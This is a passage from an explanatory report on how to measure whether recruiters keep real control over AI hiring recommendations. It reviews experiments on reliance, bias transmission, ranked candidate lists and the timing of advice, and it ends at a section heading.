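An employer could hardly assign random recommendations to real applicants, but it could hide the software's output on a random selection of files and compare the decisions on those files with decisions on the rest. This would show how often the output changes decisions overall, though not which ones it changed. An influence of 41 points also doesn't show whether the advice was worth following.

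### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that take the quality of the advice into account. Both use only cases where the person and the AI first disagree:

relative AI reliance = times the person was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was correct

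relative self-reliance = times the person was right and rejected wrong advice ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose that each of Tom's 40 disagreements has a right answer, and that the software is right on 24 of them and Tom on 16. He switches on 30 files, but it makes a great difference which 30:

| | Tom can often spot bad advice | Tom cannot tell good advice from bad |
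|---|---|---|
| Switches when the software is right (24 files) | 24 | 18 |
| Switches when the software is wrong (16 files) | 6 | 12 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 63% | 25% |
| Correct final decisions out of 40 | 34 | 22 |

If Tom cannot tell good advice from bad, he would do better to follow all of it, which would give him 24 correct decisions. His two percentages would then add up to 100%, as they do for anyone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A high score on one measure alone can be misleading, since someone who never follows advice has perfect self-reliance.

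Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them AI advice that was correct half the time. When participants who received no explanation of the advice disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time if it was wrong (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because participants switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance was 38.9% and relative self-reliance was 69.5%, which suggests that people were slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

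A simpler and more common approach measures how often people agree with correct advice and disagree with incorrect advice across all cases. This score can rise even if people get no better at catching mistakes. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), it rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons when participants received explanations, but they overrode about the same share of wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) doubts that a person provides meaningful oversight if explanations merely lead to blind trust.

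Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI confirms a person's first opinion, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person then relied on. But confirmation may still affect control. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. A recruiter about to reread a doubtful application may decide not to when she sees that the software shares her first impression, and measures of switching would not detect this.

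The larger obstacle in hiring is that somebody has to know the right answer, and employers seldom know it for the applicants they reject. Raees and Papangelis note that most of this research uses tasks with fixed answers, and in 20 of their 22 studies the participants were novices. A panel of experienced recruiters could supply the answers for a hiring experiment, but a recruiter who disagreed with the panel would not necessarily be wrong.

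### Why self-reports err in both directions

People can overstate their control because they do not notice an influence, or because they know that good recruiters are supposed to think for themselves. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who called the recommendations "not important" changed their choices substantially in some conditions. This mismatch is limited evidence that they overstated their control, because participants gave one rating at the end for three rounds of very different advice, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

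People can also understate their control. Nora may well call the software "very important" because it reassured her on 90 applications, although it changed none of her decisions. A manager whose new hire turned out badly has a reason to say the software made the choice, and so does a recruiter who wants to please an employer that just bought the software.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so differences in self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the remaining variation may come from the behavioural measure, which also counts cases like Nora's, in which the person would have reached the same answer anyway. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without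 explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although people who saw explanations followed correct advice more often.

### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate doesn't prove that hiring software gives good advice, as an employer may claim, or that recruiters rubber-stamp it, as a critic may claim. If a recruiter overrides 3 recommendations in 100, the software may have made 3 mistakes, all of which she caught, or 30, of which she missed 27.

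Easy cases lower the override rate further. Suppose that 180 of 200 applicants lack a licence that the job requires, so both the software and any recruiter would reject them. A recruiter who defers to the software on the other 20 has an override rate of 0%. A recruiter who ignores the software and happens to disagree with it on half of those 20 has a rate of 5%. If the employer reports the rate for all 200 applications, the two recruiters differ by only 5 percentage points, although they differ by 50 points on the 20 applications that weren't easy cases.

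A low override rate may only mean that recruiters are avoiding the paperwork an override requires. A high rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a recruiter who rejects advice at random will also produce one.

A better test is to plant mistakes that anyone who reads the file should catch, such as an "advance" mark on an applicant without the required licence, and count how many recruiters override. This works without knowing how the applicant would have done in the job. The employer has to correct any mistakes the recruiters miss before they affect a real applicant. Recruiters who expect planted mistakes will probably read more carefully than usual. A recruiter who catches every missing licence may also still accept subtler bad advice.

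### Candidates who disappear before the person looks

A filter could have removed 400 other applications before Nora and Tom screened their 100. Every measure so far uses only the applications they saw. Nora's switch fraction would still be 0%, and she would look entirely independent, even if the filter had removed most of the people she would have chosen.

One way to detect this is to take a random sample of the rejected applications and mix them into the recruiter's pile, with no scores or labels. The labels matter, because she may judge an application more harshly if she knows that the software rejected it. The estimate is

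wrongly removed, by her judgement = applications removed × share of the sample that she advances

If Nora receives 50 of the 400 and advances 3, the estimate is 400 × 3/50, or 24 people. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 66.

Researchers can also let someone search without the filter. Nora could choose her ten favourites from all 500 applications, and the researcher could then check how many are among the software's 100. Four missing favourites would not by themselves be evidence against the software, because recruiters disagree with each other too. To account for this, Tom could cut the same 500 down to 100 by hand. If his list also lacks four of Nora's ten, the software removed no more of her favourites than a colleague did. Reading 500 applications twice takes a long time, so this is more practical as an occasional study than as a routine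 check.

Both methods can still miss influence that began when the criteria were set. If a chatbot has turned a manager's preference into a requirement, Nora will reject the sampled applicants for the same reason the software did, and the filter will seem to work. To catch the mistake, someone has to judge the sample against the manager's original request, for example by going back to the recording of the first call.

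### Time, clicks and eye movements

Researchers can also look for signs that a person examined an application at all. Time per file is the easiest sign to collect, and it works best as evidence that someone did not read the file. A recruiter who rejects 40 applicants in two minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, which is enough to notice a missing licence but not to assess a work history. A long time is harder to interpret, because the file may have been open while the recruiter was doing something else. In an experiment with a time limit, the duration may mostly reflect the limit. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes per round, or about one minute for each qualified résumé, to imitate the pressure of real screening.

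Click logs can show whether the recruiter opened the CV, whether she did so before or after opening the score, and whether she ever looked at the list of rejected applicants. What people consult may also indicate how much they rely on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more.

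Eye-tracking uses a camera to record where a recruiter looks, in what order and for how long. It can show whether she noticed a score that appears beside every name, which a log cannot show because she does not have to click on the score. But she may look at a score and disregard it, or read every line of a CV looking for reasons to agree with the software. She may also be more careful than usual because she knows the camera is there.

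These signs are more useful when combined with random variation. If hiding the score changes Tom's decisions mainly on applications he closes within ten seconds, he is probably using the score instead of reading. If it changes them just as much on applications he studies for ten minutes, telling him to slow down is unlikely to help.

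## Experiments on whether people follow AI recommendations

Experiments have produced widely different results on how readily people follow AI recommendations in hiring. When the AI strongly favoured one racial group in the résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, online workers favoured the same group in 85% to 91% of cases. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested HR and banking professionals. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The professionals presumably knew more about judging applicants, but their task, the way they were paid and the information they had about the AI were also different. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

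### Advice with nothing behind it

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 US residents through Prolific, a paid-study website, and had usable data from 528. The participants were not professional recruiters, although 39.2% reported a little experience in hiring or managing people. The experiment used eight high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner, with average pay of at least $110,000, and eight low-status occupations, such as usher, with average pay of $30,000 to $35,000. In the trials with AI, participants picked three of five candidates, and a green tick or red cross beside each candidate showed whether the AI recommended them.

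The researchers, not a working AI, assigned the ticks and crosses. In the strongly biased trials, they recommended both candidates of one racial group and nobody else, so even participants who followed the recommendations had to choose one person with a red cross. For the moderately biased trials, they had three real language models rank the same résumés under different names, then favoured White candidates about as often as those models did. They also ran reversed versions of these trials that favoured the other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates) equally often.

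| What the AI favoured | Participants favoured White candidates, high-status jobs | Participants favoured White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White candidates, strongly | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| White candidates, moderately | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Neither group | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| No AI | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| The other group, moderately | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| The other group, strongly | 9.3% | 13.8% |

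In the moderate trials for high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

The 90.4% figure counts choices of two White candidates and one person from the other group, so White candidates got about 63% of the interviews in those trials, not 90%. A few ticks and crosses from the AI still had a large effect. A White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview, compared with 55% for an equally qualified candidate from the other group. Without AI, both had about a 75% chance.

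Wilson and colleagues analyzed 1,526 of the original 2,300 trials. They dropped 345 because the participant chose the plainly unqualified candidate and 429 because of an error in the recommendations. Since the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, dropping those 345 trials may make participants look slightly more likely to follow its recommendations than they were.

A more important limit is that the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. They also received the same $8.65 whomever they chose. A person with four minutes and no strong preference has little reason to resist the AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people let an AI choose between equally good candidates for them, even when it chooses by race. It doesn't show that they would pass over a clearly better candidate. Equally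 good candidates may well be common where hundreds of people apply for one job, so the finding still matters.

The work histories were also imperfectly matched in quality. Each had only about five ratings, and the four histories for home health aides differed a good deal. But the researchers varied the names and the recommendations separately from the work histories, so small differences in quality are unlikely to explain shifts of 40 points.

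Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, also tested advice with no information in it. They collected professional biographies from the web and removed the opening sentence, which named the person's occupation. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, saw eight biographies at a time, four from one occupation and four from a similar one. For example, they had to pick the four surgeons from a set that also included four physicians. Some workers did this alone and others saw an AI's picks, which in one version of the experiment were random.

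Averaged over six occupations, people working alone were right 57.5% of the time and people with the random AI were right 56.5% of the time. Peng and colleagues conclude that the random advice did not impede performance, but it did influence people's choices. The accuracy figures, combined with how often people accepted wrong recommendations, imply that people agreed with the random AI on about 68% of the biographies. People who never saw its picks matched them only 50% of the time. The random AI pulled people towards right and wrong answers about equally, so the effects on accuracy cancelled out. An employer that checked only the accuracy of its recruiters' decisions would not have noticed that the software had changed any of them.

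### Bias that people might notice

People may still follow a biased AI even when they notice the bias. When Wilson and colleagues asked participants at the end of the experiment about the AI's recommendations, 52.5% rated them as good and 48.9% called them moderately important. Participants who called them poor still followed them in some conditions. When the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6 points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

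Among participants who called the recommendations "not important", strong recommendations that fitted a common stereotype, with White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, changed choices by only 4 points on average. Equally strong recommendations that went against the stereotype changed them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar bias and discount it, but miss an unfamiliar one. If so, bias training built on familiar examples would leave people open to new biases that an AI picks up.

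The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 130 participants saw each combination of job status and direction of bias, and this exploratory analysis splits those groups further by their answers.

Wilson and colleagues find some support in an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 people worked through 520 scenarios with an AI that favoured either German or Turkish candidates. People relied on the AI less when they noticed that it was biased. However, noticing the bias may not have caused them to rely on it less, because someone who reads every application closely is more likely both to spot a bias and to form their own opinion.

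Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, having people take an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words and faces into categories. Researchers interpret faster sorting of some pairs, such as White faces with words like "competent", as a sign of an unconscious association. Employers already use such tests in bias training. In half of the design, participants took the test before screening, and in the other half they took it afterwards. Among those who took it first, preference in high-status jobs was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the change was in low-status jobs, where preference was 12.6% lower.

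These are trends at best. The overall interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (p = .006), but none of the direct comparisons between groups was. People's test scores did not help predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it probably comes from being reminded that stereotypes exist. The interaction also did not involve the AI's recommendations. Wilson and colleagues describe the test as a way to make people more resilient to biased AI, but the result fits equally well with people stereotyping a little less in general and following the AI just as much.

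The results of Peng and colleagues suggest that some biased models pass on their bias and others do not. They measured bias as the difference between the rates at which women and men in an occupation were correctly identified. One model, a "bag of words" that considers which words appear but not their order, correctly identified male surgeons more often than female surgeons, with a gap of 16 percentage points. People working alone had a gap of 6 points, which was not statistically significant. With the model's advice, their gap was also 16 points. With advice from a neural network that had a gap of 7 points, their gap was 3 points.

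Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network made people less biased and the bag of words made them more biased. Two of their results make this less certain. They describe the neural network as unbiased, but their table marks its gap as significant in three of the six occupations. And people given random advice about surgeons had a gap of 13 points, although the random picks had no significant bias. Some of the 16 points may therefore have come from the people, or from chance.

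### Professionals who knew what the AI took into account

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which the Joint Research Centre told participants about the bias instead of leaving them to notice it. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from HR and half from banking.

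To create applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers had 528 members of the public spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. The number of correct sums counted as each person's performance in an imaginary job. Each HR professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and hired one from each pair. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their hires had solved. In a similar task, the bankers chose whom to lend to and earned what the borrower paid back.

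About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told everyone which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the two kinds of AI equally, so the warning did not lower reliance. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, reports that overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" whether or not the AI was fair. However, they did not follow either kind very much. Most would have earned significantly more money by following the AI on every pair than they did by making their own choices. The professionals with AI earned no more than those without it.

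Although the AI had only a weak influence on each choice, it changed the overall pattern. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. Low adherence can still allow a visible change in discrimination if the initial preference for women was small, because a small influence is then enough to reverse it. So an employer cannot assume that recruiters protect applicants from a biased AI by often overriding it.

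Gaudeul and colleagues also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, which provides unusually direct evidence about control. Professionals who said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, and this link was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. This suggests that the professionals kept their actual control, including the ability to discriminate. The fair AI removed the average preference for women, but individuals who preferred one gender or nationality still acted on that preference.

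The researchers call the low adherence algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The professionals' lost earnings support this interpretation, but the design may have encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. Before making any choices, each professional saw a table of their own stated preferences, and then the AI's preferences in the same format. Someone who had just seen that they rated the interview as highly important had a reason to disagree with an AI that ranked it lower. The professionals also got no feedback on whether the AI had been right, and an experienced recruiter could reasonably doubt that age and income predict how fast someone adds.

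Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants fit both explanations. The interviewees were happy for AI to analyse data but doubted that it could judge an interview, and they thought they could assess individual cases better themselves. They complained about the lack of feedback and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If an employer had told them to follow the AI, adherence would probably have been far higher than 55%.

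### Whether accuracy explains it

People can favor accurate advice over inaccurate advice only if they can tell them apart. Workers in the experiment by Peng and colleagues had almost no way to do so, because the screen showed the AI's picks without indicating how reliable they were. The neural network was right 85% of the time and the random AI 50% of the time. Yet the reported figures imply that workers agreed with the neural network on about 69% of biographies and with the random AI on about 68%.

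People agreed with the bag-of-words model about 80% of the time, although it was slightly less accurate than the neural network (83%). They also accepted 76% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62% for each of the other two. People working alone matched each trained model's choices 56% of the time, so the difference did not arise because the bag-of-words model's choices were closer to what people would have chosen anyway. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to make sense of a model that relies on individual words. A mention of operating theatres, for example, could lead both the model and the reader to mistake someone else's biography for a surgeon's. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people are most likely to miss a model's mistakes when those mistakes seem reasonable to them.

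Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did tell people how accurate the AI was. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each screened 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether to call each applicant for an interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international OECD survey of adult skills that had tested everyone's mathematics, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

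Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated these figures. The recruiters judged the first 4 applications alone and the next 8 with their AI, and learned after each of these 12 whether they were right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

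When recruiters could read about and test an AI's accuracy, they followed the weakest AI on 53.1% of applications, the middle one on 73.9% and the near-perfect one on 84.9%. All three groups were professional recruiters doing the same task for the same pay, so perceived accuracy alone can substantially increase how often people agree with an AI. Something else must explain why the online workers followed random picks so often, most likely that they had no better source of information.

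Following the AI more did not make the recruiters much better at their task. Peng and colleagues' figures in this table are averages over the six occupations.

| Experiment and AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, random | 57.5% | 50% | 56.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, neural network | 57.5% | 85% | 66% |
| Peng and colleagues, bag of words | 57.5% | 83% | 71.5% |
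| Dell’Acqua, weakest AI | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| Dell'Acqua, middle AI | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Dell'Acqua, near-perfect AI | 72% | over 99% | 85% |

Whenever the AI was clearly better than the person, the person with the AI did worse than the AI alone. The economist Collins (2024) concludes in *Human-AI collaboration* that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. If anything, he argues, the recruiters with the middle AI were too attentive, because they would have got 85% right by accepting all its recommendations.

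Dell'Acqua's averages suggest that the middle AI made about 15 mistakes per 100 applications, and that recruiters caught roughly 8 of these and accepted the other 7. Recruiters also overrode about 18 correct recommendations. They had plenty of control over the outcome, but their overrides were wrong more often than right.

For the weakest AI, the same calculation implies that recruiters caught about 24 of its 25 mistakes and overrode 23 correct recommendations. Catching nearly every mistake seems implausible for people who got 28% of applications wrong on their own. The 53.1% may not measure simple agreement, or the published averages may obscure something. The ranking of the three AIs is probably right, but the exact rate for the weakest one is less certain.

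Collins's conclusion also depends on the kind of task. In both experiments, there was a correct answer for every candidate, and the AIs were built from the same sort of data that supplied those answers. A recruiter choosing a payroll analyst has neither a known correct answer nor an AI built that way. She may also know things that a CV leaves out. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could not, because they and the AI both judged people from a survey. These experiments are therefore better evidence of when people follow advice than of when they should follow it.

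### Whether effort explains it

Dell'Acqua's title echoes the worry of Athey and colleagues that a good AI makes people less attentive. In his simpler model, a recruiter either makes an effort to learn the truth about a candidate or relies on the AI's signal, which takes no effort. The recruiter checks less as the AI becomes more precise, and makes the most mistakes when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect.

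The experiment supports part of this. Recruiters with no AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application, those with the weakest AI spent about 30, and those with the middle AI spent about 19. The difference between the last two groups is large and statistically clear.

If a good AI makes recruiters less attentive, those who have one should spend less time than those who have none, but the difference was only a second, well within the margin of error. Recruiters in every group also clicked to open parts of an application about the same number of times, around eight. The weakest AI may instead have slowed recruiters down. Perhaps they stopped to think when its recommendation differed from their own judgment, which would take time without requiring more clicks. The middle AI seems to have left recruiters about as attentive as they were already.

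The extra time made little difference to accuracy. On the yes-or-no decisions, recruiters with the weakest AI were right about one percentage point more often than those with the middle AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence to give a score from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the weakest AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this measure, which is borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after accounting for experience and initial accuracy). According to the abstract, recruiters with the weakest AI learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over recruiters with no AI was practically the same in the first and second halves of the task.

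In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, but the difference was not significant. Popular accounts have overstated the result. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI.

Collins also points out that the AIs' descriptions differed in more than the percentages. The middle AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weakest had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that the percentages had no effect, and that an employer could keep recruiters alert by describing a good AI more modestly. The practice round makes this a little less likely, because recruiters also saw how often the AI was right. But it had only eight applications, too few to reliably tell 75% from 85%, so the wording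 could have mattered. Collins expects the differences in accuracy to vanish if someone repeats the experiment, but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would hold up.

### Whether expertise explains it

Dell'Acqua attributes much of his result to experienced recruiters, who he says were more likely to think for themselves. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those who reported considerable HR experience gained 3.1 percentage points in accuracy from the weakest AI, while the less experienced gained 0.4. With the near-perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the less experienced gained 16.8. These results fit the idea that experience makes people more willing to override any AI, which improves their accuracy when the AI is often wrong but reduces it when the AI is almost always right.

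The difference may be chance, however. The gap of 2.7 points for the weakest AI is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3.1 points if the two groups are independent. The gap of 5.9 points for the near-perfect AI is about one and a half times its standard error, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study also counted recruiters as experienced if they agreed that they had a lot of experience, so the measure may partly reflect confidence. Confident recruiters would override the AI more often whether or not they had learned anything from their years in the job.

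In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that AI recommendations had less influence on participants who had hired or managed others than on those who had not. Probably few of the experienced participants had screened résumés for a living, so the result is weak evidence about full-time recruiters.

Comparing the experiments doesn't settle the role of expertise either. Professionals resisted the advice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, but Dell'Acqua's professionals followed a near-perfect AI on 85% of applications. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a financial reason to follow the AI but no way to find that out, while Dell'Acqua's were told the AI's success rate in their instructions and had a chance to check it. Among the online workers, those who saw equally good candidates had nothing to lose by following the AI, and those who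 sorted biographies were not much better than chance on their own. The workers' lack of a firm opinion, or of any reason to stick to it, would explain both results without reference to expertise.

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give recruiters and novices the same candidates, advice and pay. None of the four larger experiments did this. The candidates would also need to differ in quality, and the AI would sometimes have to recommend the worse one, because recruiters can't demonstrate skill by choosing between equally good candidates.

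## Experiments that change the candidate list or the way advice is given

An employer worried about how AI steers its recruiters can change the list of candidates they see, or change when and how the advice appears. Researchers have tested both, though only some of the studies involved hiring and most date from 2019 to 2021. Their age is less of a problem than it could be, because the researchers mostly wrote the "AI" output themselves and studied how people reacted to it. But those reactions may have changed now that many people use chatbots every day.

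### Lists with a fixed share of women

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which preceded their experiment with biographies, tested whether people choose more women when a list contains more women. Over 4,900 Mechanical Turk workers each saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 occupations and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend who needed, say, a plumber or a neurologist. The profiles were similar in education and experience, and the researchers assigned male and female names at random. Each list had two, four or six women, and about 100 people saw each version for each occupation. The list stood in for the output of a screening program, though no software recommended any candidates.

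There are 70 ways to pick four people from four women and four men, and only one of them gives four women. If gender made no difference, about 1.4 out of 100 participants would be expected to pick four women by chance, but 16 did so for obstetrician-gynaecologists.

That was an exception, as picks from the balanced list did not differ significantly from chance in ten of the 14 occupations. The ten included plumbers and orthopaedic surgeons, although women make up only 3.5% and 5.3% of those workforces. Peng and colleagues conclude that a balanced list can correct for a skewed labour market.

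For seven of the ten occupations, the lists with two and six women also gave results close to chance. Women made up about a quarter of participants' picks when they were a quarter of the list, and about three-quarters when they were three-quarters of it. Participants freely chose which individuals to recommend, but whoever composed the list largely determined how many women they recommended. The standard error on each share is about two percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a mild preference.

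Participants did show a preference in the other four occupations. Women received 60% of the picks for gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, mostly because female participants favoured them, whether the list had two, four or six women. Participants favoured men as dermatologists, giving women 45% of the picks. Women received 47% of the picks for urologists, but the evidence of a preference there is weak because it depends almost entirely on six participants who picked no women, when chance predicts 1.4 such participants.

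Peng and colleagues also report that these preferences disappear when they count only each participant's first choice. They suggest that people judge the top candidate on competence and rely more on gender as they tire. This is plausible for nannies, because women received only 53% of first choices. But women received 59% of first choices for gynaecologists, practically the same as their share of all picks, so that preference probably persisted and first choices, a quarter of the data, were too few to detect it.

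### Rankings adjusted for gender

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, kept every candidate on the list and changed only the order. They took three sets of ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and gave them new names. Each set had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The 1,079 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, played the employer and picked four workers each for a shopping job, an event and a house move. For each worker, participants saw the number of completed tasks, the share of positive reviews and a reliability score.

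Some participants saw the site's own order, some saw a random order, and others saw an adjusted order. The adjusted order fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate available while keeping the share of women near a target of 42%, their share on the site. It put the three women in second, fourth and sixth place. Women were 30% of the candidates, so they would have received about 30% of the picks if gender, rank and record made no difference.

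| Women's share of picks | Site's order | Random order | Adjusted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

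The order had a large effect on participants' first choice and a small effect on who made their top four. The first-choice effect arose even though all ten candidates fitted on one screen, and it would probably be larger in a list of 200. But participants had some reason to follow the order, because the researchers had told them that the algorithm used full résumés they could not see.

Randomly ordering the candidates was enough to produce half to two-thirds of the gain in first choices. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing the site's order, which had placed women low, and the rest came from deliberately moving them up.

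The effect of the adjusted order also depended on the workers' records, so participants did not simply pick whoever was near the top. In the set where the men had completed far more tasks, the adjusted order raised women's share of all picks for the moving job only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In a set where the women's records were similar to the men's, their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the set where the women had better records, participants already gave them 41% to 49% of the picks under the site's order, and the adjustment changed little.

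They also chose fewer women for moving (1.06 of four picks on average) than for the event (1.24) or shopping (1.23). When the researchers swapped the genders, so that each list had seven women and three men, the men did best in the moving job, but that difference could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a persistent preference like this dampens the effect of a fair ranking. Their figures don't quite fit that conclusion, because the adjustment gained women the most in the moving job. Women still ended up with a lower share there because they started from a lower one, so the adjusted order seems to have worked without removing the preference.

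### What a persistent preference says about control

If people keep the same preference when the list changes, that is evidence that they have actual control. The participants who favoured female nannies did so whatever mix of candidates they saw, so their own judgement affected the outcome. This might reassure an employer worried about rubber-stamping, but it wouldn't reassure a man applying to be a nanny, because the preference counts against him. A recruiter who can raise the rating of a candidate the software underrated can also mark down every woman who applies to a removal firm, and an employer can't easily allow one while preventing the other.

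Some of these preferences are not prejudices. Peng and colleagues asked participants to help a friend find a doctor, and those who recommended female gynaecologists overwhelmingly said that their friend would prefer one. That is a reasonable basis for advising a friend, but a hospital that hired for the same reason would be treating male doctors worse because of their gender. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people prefer than of how they would behave as employers.

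People may also correct a list on purpose. Sühr and colleagues read 100 of the longer written answers and found that about 12% described a deliberate attempt to balance men and women. Some participants chose against a group in one job and "made up for it" in another. If recruiters do this at work, they may duplicate or partly undo an adjustment the employer has already made, because neither knows what the other is doing. Showing recruiters how the software ordered the list would at least let them account for the ordering.

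Neither study measured how much control participants felt they had, or shows whether changing the list lowers the quality of hires, since one used equivalent candidates and the other did not observe job performance. They do show that changing the list can change outcomes without requiring anything more of the person choosing, which is also why it gives control to whoever sets the target.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

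Another approach keeps the candidate list the same but delays the advice. Langer, König and Busch (2020) tested this in *Changing the means of managerial work*, using a hiring task in a German laboratory. The 122 participants, most of them students, imagined that they were hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they could listen to six applicants introduce themselves in recordings of about a minute, and then chose one. One group saw a ranking of the applicants before listening. Another saw it only after making an initial choice, which they could then change. A third group had no ranking.

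The ranking graded two applicants A, two B and two C. It was always right, because the researchers had written the applicants' speeches to fit the grades and checked in a separate test that readers could tell them apart. They did not tell participants how reliable the ranking was.

The task was too easy to show whether the ranking helped. By the fourth round, nearly everyone chose an A applicant, with or without the ranking. In the first three rounds, the groups with a ranking did slightly better than the group without, but the difference could be chance (p = .07). The ranking did not save time. Participants who saw it first took an average of 346 seconds per round, and those with no ranking took 347. Those who saw it afterwards took 363, about 5% longer, which may also be chance.

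The timing did affect how participants felt. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the ranking afterwards rated their satisfaction with their decisions at about 6.0, compared with 5.8 for those who saw it first and 5.7 for those who didn't see it. Their confidence in their ability to select staff also rose more over the session, by 0.7 points compared with 0.3 and 0.5 in the other two groups, respectively. The groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Langer and colleagues had expected people who saw the ranking first to feel less responsible, because the software would seem to have already made the decision.

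The same ranking pleased people more when it came second. Langer and colleagues suggest that this was because participants treated it as feedback. It confirmed their initial choice in 84% of cases, so most of them were correctly told that they had been right. But a recruiter whose prejudice matches a bias in the software would get the same confirmation, and would presumably become more confident too.

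Delaying the ranking therefore raised satisfaction and confidence, which are close to but not the same as perceived control. The experiment can't show whether it raised actual control. Testing that would rely on the 16% of cases in which the ranking disagreed with the first choice, only about 35 decisions, and would require some of the advice to be wrong. The delay also gives employers the record of first opinions they need to calculate a switch fraction.

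### Making people think first

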